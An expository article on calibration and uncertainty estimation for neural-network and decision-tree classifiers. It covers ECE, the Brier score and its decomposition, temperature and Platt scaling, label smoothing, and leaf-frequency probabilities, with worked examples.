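# Uncertainty estimation in neural networks and decision-tree models: calibration, hard boundaries, outliers and distribution shift

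## What does it mean for an uncertainty estimate to be right?

Uncertainty estimation is the study of how far people can trust a machine-learning model's predictions. Most of it concerns classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "will default" and "will repay", or chest X-rays into "diseased" and "no finding". Neural networks and decision trees are two widely used families of classifiers. A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums, with weights learned in training, and is the usual choice for images and text. A decision tree sends the input through a series of yes-or-no questions (is the income above 30,000?) until it reaches an end region, called a leaf. Practitioners usually combine many trees, typically for data in tables. Models of both families can output a probability for each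 class as well as the most likely class. An insurer needs the probability because a 6% chance of an accident calls for a higher premium than a 2% chance, although the predicted class is "no accident" both times.

Most people look first at accuracy, the share of cases whose class was predicted correctly, but it depends very little on the size of the probabilities. With two classes, it matters only whether each probability is above or below 0.5, so a classifier that gives 0.51 to every case it labels positive has the same accuracy as one that gives 0.99 to the same cases. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) tested this by simulation in *From Uncertainty to Precision*. They generated data sets of 2,000 cases with known true probabilities, distorted those probabilities (by cubing them or taking the cube root, for example), and treated the results as a model's predictions. Cubing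 keeps the cases in the same order of risk, and the traditional performance metrics did not deteriorate even though the probabilities were now wrong.

### Calibration

What the distorted numbers had lost is calibration. A two-class model is calibrated if, among all cases to which it gives probability p, a share p turns out positive, and this holds for every p that it outputs:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

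X is the input, Y is the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative), f(X) is the model's output, and the vertical bar means "given that". This definition can be extended to more than two classes in several ways, some stricter than others.

- Top-class calibration concerns only the predicted class. Among cases where the model's confidence is p, the prediction is correct in a share p: P(Y = predicted class | confidence = p) = p.
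- Class-wise calibration makes the same demand of each class k separately: P(Y = k | fₖ(X) = p) = p.
- Multiclass calibration conditions on the whole list of probabilities s at once: P(Y = k | f(X) = s) = sₖ for every k.

Papers use different names for the same kind of calibration. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the top-class version "top-label calibration", while *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) calls it "confidence calibration" and uses "top-label" for a stricter condition.

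A model can be calibrated top-class and class-wise but not multiclass. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three classes. The model outputs six different lists of probabilities, all equally often. When the output is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the classes occur with frequencies (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). When it is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they occur with frequencies (0, 0.7, 0.3). The first class gets 0.1 in both lists and occurs in 10% of the cases on average over the two, so a check of that class alone finds no error, although both lists are wrong. The other four lists follow the same pattern, and the predicted class, which always gets 0.6, is correct 60% of the time overall. Whether this matters depends on the use. The paper also describes a car's camera system that outputs 0.9 for "no creature" and puts the remaining 0.1 on either "person"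 or "animal". A top-class check treats these two outputs as identical, though the car should perhaps react differently to them.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier is always calibrated if it divides the inputs into groups, in any way, and gives every member of a group the true class frequencies of that group. The classifier is perfect if every input is its own group. If all inputs form a single group, every case gets the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the class. Shaker and Hüllermeier give the example of a football forecaster who announces a 60% chance of a home win before every match, whoever is playing. If home teams win 60% of matches, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless.

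A calibrated 0.6 describes a group of cases, and the true probability can differ from case to case within the group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate this with a calibrated cancer-risk model. Of the people to whom it gives 0.6, 60% have cancer, but they could consist of one half in which everyone has it and another half in which 20% do. Knowing the true probability for every input is a far stronger property, which Shaker and Hüllermeier call instance-wise calibration. In general, nobody can verify it or even estimate it from data without further assumptions, because each case happens once and has one outcome. The practical notion of calibration is weaker, but a person can check it by counting.

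### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. Each point represents the cases whose predicted probabilities fall in one bin of the range from 0 to 1. Its horizontal position is the average prediction in that bin, and its vertical position is the observed frequency of the event. If the model is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the predicted probabilities were too high.

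When data are scarce, a reliability diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. They instead fit the best non-decreasing step function to the data and use each flat stretch as a bin. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. Many published diagrams lack such a band, which makes it hard to tell whether a departure from the diagonal reflects miscalibration or chance.

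The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n cases in all and n(b) of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ [n(b) / n] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins,

where acc(b) is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf(b) the average confidence. For one fixed class, the frequency of that class takes the place of accuracy, and its average predicted probability the place of confidence.

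Wide bins can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model gives 50 cases a probability of 0.1, of which 20% turn out positive, and another 50 cases a probability of 0.6, of which 50% turn out positive. Both groups are off by 0.1, so if each group has its own bin, the ECE for the positive class is 0.1. If all 100 cases share a single bin, the average prediction is 0.35 and the observed frequency is 35%, so the ECE is zero.

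Narrow bins, by contrast, can make the error look too large. If a bin holds ten cases, each with a true probability of 0.8, the observed share will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average through chance alone. With a thousand cases, the typical difference is about 0.01. ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so these chance deviations don't cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidence values resembling those of a real image-recognition network. With samples of 200 cases and the customary 15 bins, the binned error was systematically too large. (They used a variant that squares the gaps, but the same reasoning applies.) This bias can mislead people choosing between correction methods. The ordinary binned error led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error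 for only three of ten trained networks. Their own measure, which sets the number of bins from the data, led to the same choice for seven.

The right number of bins therefore grows with the number of test cases. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the number of bins that minimises the bound on the bias is proportional to the cube root of the number of test cases. The bound is inversely proportional to the same cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many test cases. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases did better than bins of equal width for every binned estimator they tried.

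More recently, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. The method fits a correction to the model's probabilities on one part of the test data, then measures on the rest how much the correction reduces a suitable loss. If no correction helps, there is no sign of miscalibration. On average, the estimate is never above the true calibration error, whereas the usual bias is upward. On a benchmark of partly synthetic tasks with known true error, it was among the most accurate of 17 methods for two classes and the most accurate of 5 for more than two. It is still biased, and Berta and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest setting. An ECE of 0.03 against 0.04, on a few hundred cases and with different bins, is therefore hardly evidence that one model is better calibrated than the other.

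### Brier score and log loss

Other measures compare each probability directly with the outcome and need no bins. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of the positive class and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The multiclass version sums the squared differences over all classes before taking the mean, so with two classes it gives twice the binary score. Log loss is the mean of −log p, where p is now the probability the model gave the class that occurred.

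Squared error and log loss penalize confident mistakes very differently. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to a class that does not occur, the squared error is 0.98. If it gives 0.9999, the squared error is almost exactly 1, the maximum. The same change raises the log loss (with natural logarithms and two classes) from 4.6 to 9.2. Log loss has no upper limit, so a handful of cases can dominate the average.

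Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define as follows: the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, and for no other forecast. For the Brier score a line of algebra suffices. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

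and the only part under the forecaster's control, (p − q)², vanishes at p = q and nowhere else. The plain absolute error |p − y| lacks this property. With q = 0.7, its expected value is lowest for a forecast of 1, so anyone who minimises it learns to exaggerate. The misclassification rate sits in between: Dimitriadis and colleagues list it as proper but not strictly proper, since any forecast on the correct side of 0.5 does equally well.

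The term q(1 − q) also explains why it is hard to judge a Brier score on its own. In the simulation by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, even the true probabilities scored above 0.23, because most of them were close to 0.5. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a score of 0.15 may come from a model that nobody could improve or from a poor model on an easy problem.

### Maximum likelihood

Log loss has a second origin, in the principle by which statisticians fit most probabilistic models. A model with adjustable parameters θ gives some probability to the labels that the training data actually contain. Maximum likelihood means choosing the θ that makes this probability as high as possible. If the cases are independent, the probability of all the labels together is a product,

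L(θ) = p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × p(y₂ | x₂, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ).

A product of thousands of numbers below 1 is too small to handle comfortably, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverses the sign to get a quantity to minimise:

−log L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).

Each term is the log loss of one case, so minimising the average log loss on the training data (often called cross-entropy) is the same as maximising the likelihood. For a numerical target, such as a price, the model outputs a probability curve instead of a list of class probabilities, and each case's factor in the likelihood is the height of its curve at the observed value.

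The simplest model has one parameter, a probability p that it gives to every case. If seven of ten cases are positive, the likelihood is p⁷(1 − p)³, which is about 0.0010 at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum, about 0.0022, at p = 0.7. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore the observed frequency, which is also the probability that a decision-tree leaf commonly assigns.

Because log loss is strictly proper, models fitted with it may end up calibrated. Fernandes Machado and colleagues prove that logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the input features into a probability, becomes calibrated as the amount of data approaches infinity. The proof assumes that the true probabilities have the form the model uses and that the number of features stays fixed as the data grow. They note that earlier work by Bai and colleagues found logistic regression to be overconfident when the number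 of features grows with the data. Modern neural networks have enormous numbers of parameters, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to them.

### Splitting the score

A Brier score mixes how difficult the problem is with how good the forecasts are, but one can take it apart. Group the cases by the forecast s that they received, and write c for the observed frequency in each group and r for the frequency over all cases. Averaged over the cases,

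Brier score = r(1 − r) − mean of (c − r)² + mean of (s − c)².

The variance r(1 − r) depends only on the outcomes. The term after the minus sign is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' outcome frequencies differ from the overall frequency, and hence how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely cases. The last term is the miscalibration. The literature usually calls it "reliability", but "unreliability" is a better word because a larger value is worse.

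In the example with 100 cases, r is 0.35 and the variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The groups have frequencies of 0.2 and 0.5, each 0.15 away from 0.35, so the resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. Both forecasts are off by 0.1, so the unreliability is 0.01. Together:

0.2275 − 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.215,

which is what one gets by averaging the hundred squared errors directly. The same terms also appear as differences between scores, as *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows. Replace the forecasts 0.1 and 0.6 with the observed 0.2 and 0.5, and the score falls from 0.215 to 0.205, by exactly the unreliability. Give everyone the base rate of 0.35 instead, and the score is 0.2275, which is worse than 0.205 by exactly the resolution. Accuracy is blind to all this. The original forecasts put 65 of the 100 cases in the right class, and so does the constant 0.35.

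This split is exact only if the forecasts take a limited number of distinct values. When continuous forecasts are grouped into bins, it holds only approximately, and Dimitriadis and colleagues review decades of attempts to fix this. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split from the Brier score to proper scores in general, including log loss.

Distinguishing reliability from resolution matters in practice because they call for different remedies. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction after the fact can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Someone who learns that "0.1" from this model means 20% can read it as 0.2, but no such relabelling can separate the ten positive cases in that group from the forty negative ones.

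### What stays hidden inside a group

Those fifty cases might all have had a true probability of 0.2. Or ten of them might have been certain to turn out positive, and a better model could have picked them out. The name for the loss from lumping unlike cases together is grouping loss: the spread of the true probabilities among cases that receive the same forecast. With q for the true probability of a case given its input, the Brier score also splits as

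Brier score = mean of (s − c)² + mean of (c − q)² + mean of q(1 − q),

with c now standing for the true frequency in the group. The parts are miscalibration, grouping loss and what is irreducible. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, work through a minimal case. Half the inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and half of 0.1, and the model outputs 0.5 for all. It is perfectly calibrated. Its grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and with the irreducible 0.09 this makes a Brier score of 0.25, of which almost two thirds was avoidable. Correcting the probabilities afterwards would change nothing, since the only available operation is to replace 0.5 by another constant. The model itself has to distinguish more.

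Grouping loss is hard to measure because q is unknown, but a lower limit can be estimated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues group cases that share a forecast, say 0.7, into regions by their input features, then compare how often the outcome occurs in each region. If it occurs in 60% of cases in one region and 80% in another, different kinds of case have received the same forecast. This gives only a lower limit because cases may also differ within a region, which the comparison misses. The researchers found grouping loss in pre-trained neural networks for images and text, especially on data that differed from the training data.

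The last term, the mean of q(1 − q), corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's incomplete knowledge of how the outcomes arise, and more data could reduce it. Hofman and colleagues relate both to proper scoring rules. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that remains even when someone forecasts the true probability, and epistemic uncertainty is the loss in excess of that. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only given the available inputs. A diagnosis that is 50-50 from an X-ray alone may be nearly certain with a blood test added.

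A single probability cannot show how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric (from randomness in the outcome) and how much is epistemic (from lack of knowledge). A forecast of 0.5 may rest on ten thousand tosses of a fair coin or on complete ignorance. Representing epistemic uncertainty requires more than one number, such as a range of plausible probabilities or the spread among several models' predictions. With several models, researchers often use entropy to split the total uncertainty into the two kinds.

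### Outliers, wrong labels, strange inputs and shifted data

Much of the error in these estimates comes from the data, and four different data problems are easily confused. In the training data for a chest X-ray classifier, an outlier is a case that does not follow the pattern of the rest, such as a patient whose heart lies on the right side. Such a case can be genuine. A wrong label is an error, such as an ordinary picture of a diseased lung filed under "no finding". Some wrong labels stand out as outliers, but where healthy and diseased lungs look alike, a wrong label is indistinguishable from a correct but unlikely one. Both problems affect the model during training, because maximum likelihood fits the parameters to these cases along with all the others. That can change the probabilities the model later gives for normal patients.

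Out-of-distribution inputs can appear once the model is in use. If someone uploads a photograph of a brick wall, the model still outputs probabilities for "diseased" and "no finding" that add up to 1, although neither class applies. Distribution shift affects the cases as a whole. The hospital buys a new scanner, or the disease becomes more common, and the share of patients with the disease among those given a probability of 0.8 is no longer 80%, though each individual X-ray may look familiar. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, distinguish the two in their experiments. They test chest X-ray classifiers on data with different scanners, patient populations and disease rates, and use pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, as out-of-distribution inputs. Checking calibration on held-out data from the original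 source reveals neither problem, because those data contain no brick walls and no X-rays from the new scanner.

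## How does a neural network arrive at its probabilities, and why are they often off?

A neural network's probabilities can be wrong even when its training data contain no outliers or wrong labels and new cases resemble that data. Much of the error comes from how the network turns scores into probabilities and how training changes those scores.

The last layer of a classification network outputs one number for each class, positive or negative and of any size. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

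pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. If the logits of three classes are (3, 1, 0), their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the differences between logits matter, so (103, 101, 100) gives the same probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the correct class depends only on the margin m, the correct class's logit minus the other's: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

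Softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1 whatever the logits are. Even an untrained network's outputs therefore look like probabilities, but only training can make them informative about the input's class.

### Cross-entropy training is maximum likelihood

For training, one writes the label of each case as a list y with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy between label and prediction is

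−Σₖ yₖ log pₖ.

Only the true class's term is nonzero, so the cross-entropy for each case is −log p for the true class, which is its log loss. Minimising cross-entropy over the training set is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, with the network's weights as the parameters θ.

Training lowers this loss in small steps. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is pₖ − yₖ, so a step raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others, with larger changes when the prediction is further off. If 100 patients have identical X-rays and 70 of them are ill, the derivative for "ill" averages p − 0.7, so the upward and downward steps cancel when p = 0.7, the observed frequency.

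With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the same balance would hold for every input, and the outputs would be the true probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that this guarantee needs infinite data. In practice, overfitting and a mismatch between model and reality can make the outputs differ from the true probabilities.

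In a real training set, almost every image occurs once, with one label. For a photograph labeled "cat", the derivative of the loss with respect to the cat logit is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of "cat". The derivative is negative for every p below 1, so training on this photograph keeps pushing p up. A flexible network can treat each photograph separately, so no other examples push p back down, as 30 healthy patients with the same X-ray would for a predicted probability of disease.

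### Why the logits keep growing

With two classes, the loss on one case is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other's. A margin of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. A margin of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.018, and a margin of 6 reduces the loss to 0.002. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it further. Doubling all the weights in the last layer doubles every margin. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, this lowers the loss on all of them without changing any predicted class.

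On new data, a larger margin can increase the loss. Suppose the network is right in 90% of new cases and the predicted class always leads by the same margin. If it leads by 2, the average log loss on new data is 0.327. If it leads by 4, the average is 0.418, because the 10% of predictions that are wrong each have a loss of about 4. The lowest possible average is 0.325, at a confidence of exactly 0.9. This confidence can't be learned from the training data, because the network makes no mistakes there.

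Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes. A ResNet is an image network in which shortcuts carry information past layers. When they reduced the step size after 250 passes through the training data, both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. During the rest of the training, the error rate improved from 29% to 27% but the log loss got worse, so choosing the most accurate version of such a network also means choosing an overconfident one.

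### How large is the error?

The 2017 study compared this kind of network with LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. On CIFAR-100, LeNet had an ECE of 4.9% and the 110-layer ResNet 16.5%, although the ResNet was more accurate. Most of the image and text networks in the study had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On two easy tasks, with error rates of 2% and 3%, the ECE was below 1%.

Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. ECE was higher in networks that were deeper, had more filters per layer, or used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the ECE, which kept falling far beyond the strength that was best for accuracy. This is consistent with the growing-logits explanation, though the researchers did not claim to have shown causes.

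Four years later, the trend towards worse calibration no longer held. Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on variants of it. Newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the earlier networks. The Vision Transformer, which uses an architecture from language processing, and MLP-Mixer were among the best. Neither relies on convolutions, which are small filters that slide over the image.

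Size and training data did not explain the improvement. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For one ResNet-based model, Minderer and colleagues compared pre-training on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After correction for average overconfidence, the ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Architecture is therefore a likely cause, though the researchers present this as speculation. They also warn that such comparisons can depend on the number of bins used to calculate the ECE. Within one model family, the number of bins determined whether higher accuracy went with a higher or a lower ECE.

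They also asked how much a small difference in calibration matters if a person reviews the cases in which the model has low confidence. They compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model was cheaper overall as long as people reviewed no more than 70% of the cases.

Recent studies have found both overconfident and underconfident networks. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, trained four networks with older convolutional architectures using plain cross-entropy. The ECE was about 4% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and between 12% and 18% on CIFAR-100, much as in 2017. (They used a single random seed, so small differences between their numbers mean little.) Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence*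 that some newer image models are instead underconfident on familiar data. It therefore takes labelled data to find out whether a particular neural network is overconfident or underconfident.

### Correcting the probabilities after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained network's probabilities without retraining it. It fits a simple function from the network's outputs to the observed outcomes on labelled cases that the network did not train on, then applies this function to every new output. The cases must be held out because a network that makes no mistakes on its training data appears underconfident there, so a function fitted to that data would push its probabilities even closer to 1.

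**Platt scaling** is a method for two classes. The network has a single logit z for the positive class, and the corrected probability is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))).

Logistic regression on the held-out cases, with z as its only input, finds a and b by maximum likelihood. A value of a below 1 makes all predictions less extreme, and b shifts them all towards one class. A logit of 2 originally gives a probability of 0.88. With a = 0.5 and b = 0 it gives 0.73, and with a = 0.5 and b = −1 it gives 0.5. A nonzero b can change the predicted class in cases near the boundary.

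**Temperature scaling** works for any number of classes and has only one parameter, the temperature T. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 2, the logits (3, 1, 0) become (1.5, 0.5, 0). Their exponentials are 4.48, 1.65 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The top probability has fallen from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability, which suits an underconfident network. At T = 0.5, it is 0.98. For very large T, all three probabilities approach one third.

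Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so it doesn't change accuracy either. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and softmax preserves that order because the exponential function is increasing and all classes share the same denominator. For two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes.

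The temperature T is again the value that maximizes the likelihood of held-out data. For the example network, which always leads by a margin of 4 but is right only 90% of the time, the best temperature is 1.82. It lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.90 and the log loss from 0.418 to 0.325.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can still change which of two *cases* has the higher confidence. At temperature T = 1, the logits (3, 1, −10) give a top probability of 0.88 and the logits (3, 0, 0) give 0.91. At T = 2, the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69, so a doctor who reviews the cases with the lowest confidence first would see these two in the opposite order.

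**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher output should never get a lower corrected probability. It picks the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same function to draw reliability diagrams. Suppose five held-out cases have outputs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcomes at 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the method averages them. The corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

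The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. It assigns the same probability to outputs of 0.4 and 0.6, and it raises 0.7 to 1 on the basis of only two positive cases, which makes the log loss infinite if a later case with that output turns out negative. With more than two classes, one usually fits a separate function for each class against all the others and rescales the results to add up to 1, which can change the predicted class.

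### Which correction works best?

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on networks that classify images and documents. The table gives some of their results as ECE in per cent, computed with 15 bins. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by making each corrected logit a weighted sum of all the original logits plus a constant.

| Task and network | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
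|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 110 | 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.53 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 25.49 |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.48 | 4.77 | 1.86 | did not converge |
| News articles in 20 topics, averaging network | 8.02 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 9.1 |
| Film reviews in 5 grades, TreeLSTM | 6.71 | 1.65 | 2.56 | 2.39 |

Fitting a single parameter removed most of the calibration error on the image tasks. With 100 classes, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, so it overfitted and made calibration worse. The paper concluded that simple corrections are best.

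*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, has since qualified that conclusion. It tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set, spanning image recognition and tabular data. It ranked the methods by how much each one lowered the Brier score, because ranking by ECE would favour methods that sort predictions into bins and would ignore any loss of resolution.

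For problems with several classes, a form of matrix scaling performed best. It has as many parameters as the version that failed in 2017, but it adds penalties that keep them small. The strength of these penalties depends on the number of classes and held-out cases. On image tasks, the method beat about 95% of its competitors in an average experiment. Ordinary matrix scaling was hardly better than temperature scaling. A flexible correction can therefore work if something keeps it from overfitting. Some of the researchers had proposed the winning method themselves, but they have published the code and predictions for others to check. The ranking is based on the probabilities of all classes, and it could differ for the top class alone.

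Isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins the steps with straight lines, and smooth corrections generally beat stepped ones. For two classes, Platt scaling was among the three best methods on average when Berta and colleagues applied it to the logarithms of the probabilities, but it made classical models for tabular data worse when they applied it to the probabilities themselves, as one popular software library does. Results reported for "Platt scaling" may therefore come from different procedures.

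How much correcting the probabilities helps depends on the kind of model. On image tasks, more than 80% of the correction methods did better than leaving the networks uncorrected. For classical models on tabular data with two classes, the uncorrected models did about as well as the average correction method, and no method consistently improved on them.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, reached a similar conclusion about tabular data after testing 21 kinds of classifier, including neural networks and tree models. Platt scaling lowered the log loss in only 49.8% of cases. Isotonic regression raised the log loss slightly on average but lowered the Brier score by 3.7%. This would be expected because isotonic regression sometimes outputs 0 or 1, although the study does not test this explanation. For several of the strongest models, corrections of any kind seldom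 lowered the log loss. The researchers took the held-out cases from the training data, so part of the damage may have come from the smaller training set.

### Changing the training loss instead

Another approach is to stop the logits from growing during training. Three common methods do this by changing the loss. In the formulas below, p is the predicted probability of the true class and K is the number of classes. The last column gives the forecast that minimises the expected loss in a two-class problem where the positive class has a true probability of 0.9.

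| Training loss | Loss for one case | Best forecast if the truth is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | −Σ ỹₖ log pₖ, with ỹₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K | 0.86 |
| Entropy regularisation, α = 0.1 | −log p − αH, with H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ | 0.88 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | −(1 − p)^γ log p | 0.65 |

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets. With two classes and α = 0.1, these are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss on a training case is then lowest at a margin of 2.9 and rises at larger margins.

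Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple of the entropy H from the loss. H is large when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. At the same α, this limits confidence much less. With two classes, the margin of a training case can grow to about 10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99995, before the entropy term outweighs the cross-entropy.

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as p, the predicted probability of the correct class, rises. With γ = 3, the loss at p = 0.6 is about 300 times the loss at p = 0.9, compared with 5 times under cross-entropy. The logits can still grow without limit, but raising a probability that is already high reduces the loss very little.

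All three would make a network underconfident if the data were unlimited, as the last column of the table shows. A flexible network trained on limited data is overconfident, so they can improve calibration by partly offsetting that error. How well they offset it depends on the strength of the setting.

The gains over plain cross-entropy can be large. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 15.0%. Label smoothing reduced it to 2.4%, and temperature scaling of the original network reduced it to 2.1%. On ImageNet, label smoothing reduced the ECE from 7.1% to 3.5%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 2.2%. In the experiments by Ni and colleagues, label smoothing cut the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 14.4% to 4.3%, and focal loss cut it to 5.6%. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing barely helped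 (4.1% to 4.0%), while focal loss cut the ECE to 2.3%.

Combining a special training loss with post-hoc correction adds little and can make calibration worse. Müller and colleagues trained a network with label smoothing to translate English into German, and adjusting its temperature afterwards worsened its calibration. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) reports that, for the language models BERT and RoBERTa on familiar kinds of text, maximum-likelihood training gave much better calibration than label smoothing even without correction, and temperature scaling made the label-smoothed models worse in many cases. In image classification, Roschewitz and colleagues found that none of the special losses consistently beat cross-entropy after post-hoc calibration. When held-out labelled data are available, plain cross-entropy followed by post-hoc correction is therefore the simpler choice,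 and the special losses are mainly useful when they are not.

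## How do decision trees, forests and boosted trees estimate probabilities?

A decision tree estimates probabilities by counting training cases, not from logits. To grow a tree, the training algorithm tries every feature and every threshold (for example, is the income above 30,000?) and keeps the question that best separates the classes. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. A group becomes a leaf when it contains only one class, is too small to divide or reaches a depth limit. If n training cases land in a leaf and nₖ of them belong to class k, every new case that reaches this leaf gets the probability nₖ / n for class k.

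### Leaf frequencies and maximum likelihood

For a given set of questions, a two-class tree has one parameter per leaf, the probability p of the positive class. If leaf l holds n(l) training cases, k(l) of them positive, the likelihood of all the training labels is

L = Π p(l)^k(l) × (1 − p(l))^(n(l) − k(l)), multiplied over the leaves.

Each p(l) appears in only one factor, so each can be estimated separately. The derivative of a leaf's log-likelihood, k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), is zero at p = k/n, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is again the observed frequency.

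Likelihood can also guide the choice of questions. *Partition Tree* (Angelim and Leite, 2026) picks each split by how much it lowers the log loss on the training data. Suppose a group has ten cases, five of them positive. With p = 0.5 for every case, the total log loss is 6.93. A question that divides them into one group with four positives out of five and another with one out of five lowers the total to 5.00. Further questions that leave only positives or only negatives in each group lower it to zero. Angelim and Leite prove that a split never increases the training loss, so training likelihood can't determine when to stop splitting, much as it can't determine when a neural network should stop enlarging its margins. Tree growth has to be limited in another way, such as by a maximum depth, a minimum leaf size or pruning, which removes splits after the tree has grown.

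### Five positives out of five

Small leaves produce extreme probability estimates. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) gives an example from Provost and Domingos, whose 2003 work on probability estimation trees is a standard reference. A leaf with five training cases, all of one class, has a maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.0 for that class, even though five cases are far too few to justify certainty.

The search for good questions makes this worse. If the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, a group of five cases is pure by luck one time in 16. An algorithm that compares hundreds of possible groups will find some of these pure groups and choose them because they seem to separate the classes best. It then calculates the leaf's frequency from the same cases. Obregon describes this as a winner's curse, meaning that the candidate that wins a search usually looks better than it is.

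The Laplace correction adds one imaginary case of each class to the leaf:

p = (nₖ + 1) / (n + K),

where K is the number of classes. With two classes, five out of five becomes 6/7 = 0.857. The m-estimate adds m imaginary cases and divides them among the classes in proportion to chosen starting probabilities πₖ, often the base rates:

p = (nₖ + m πₖ) / (n + m).

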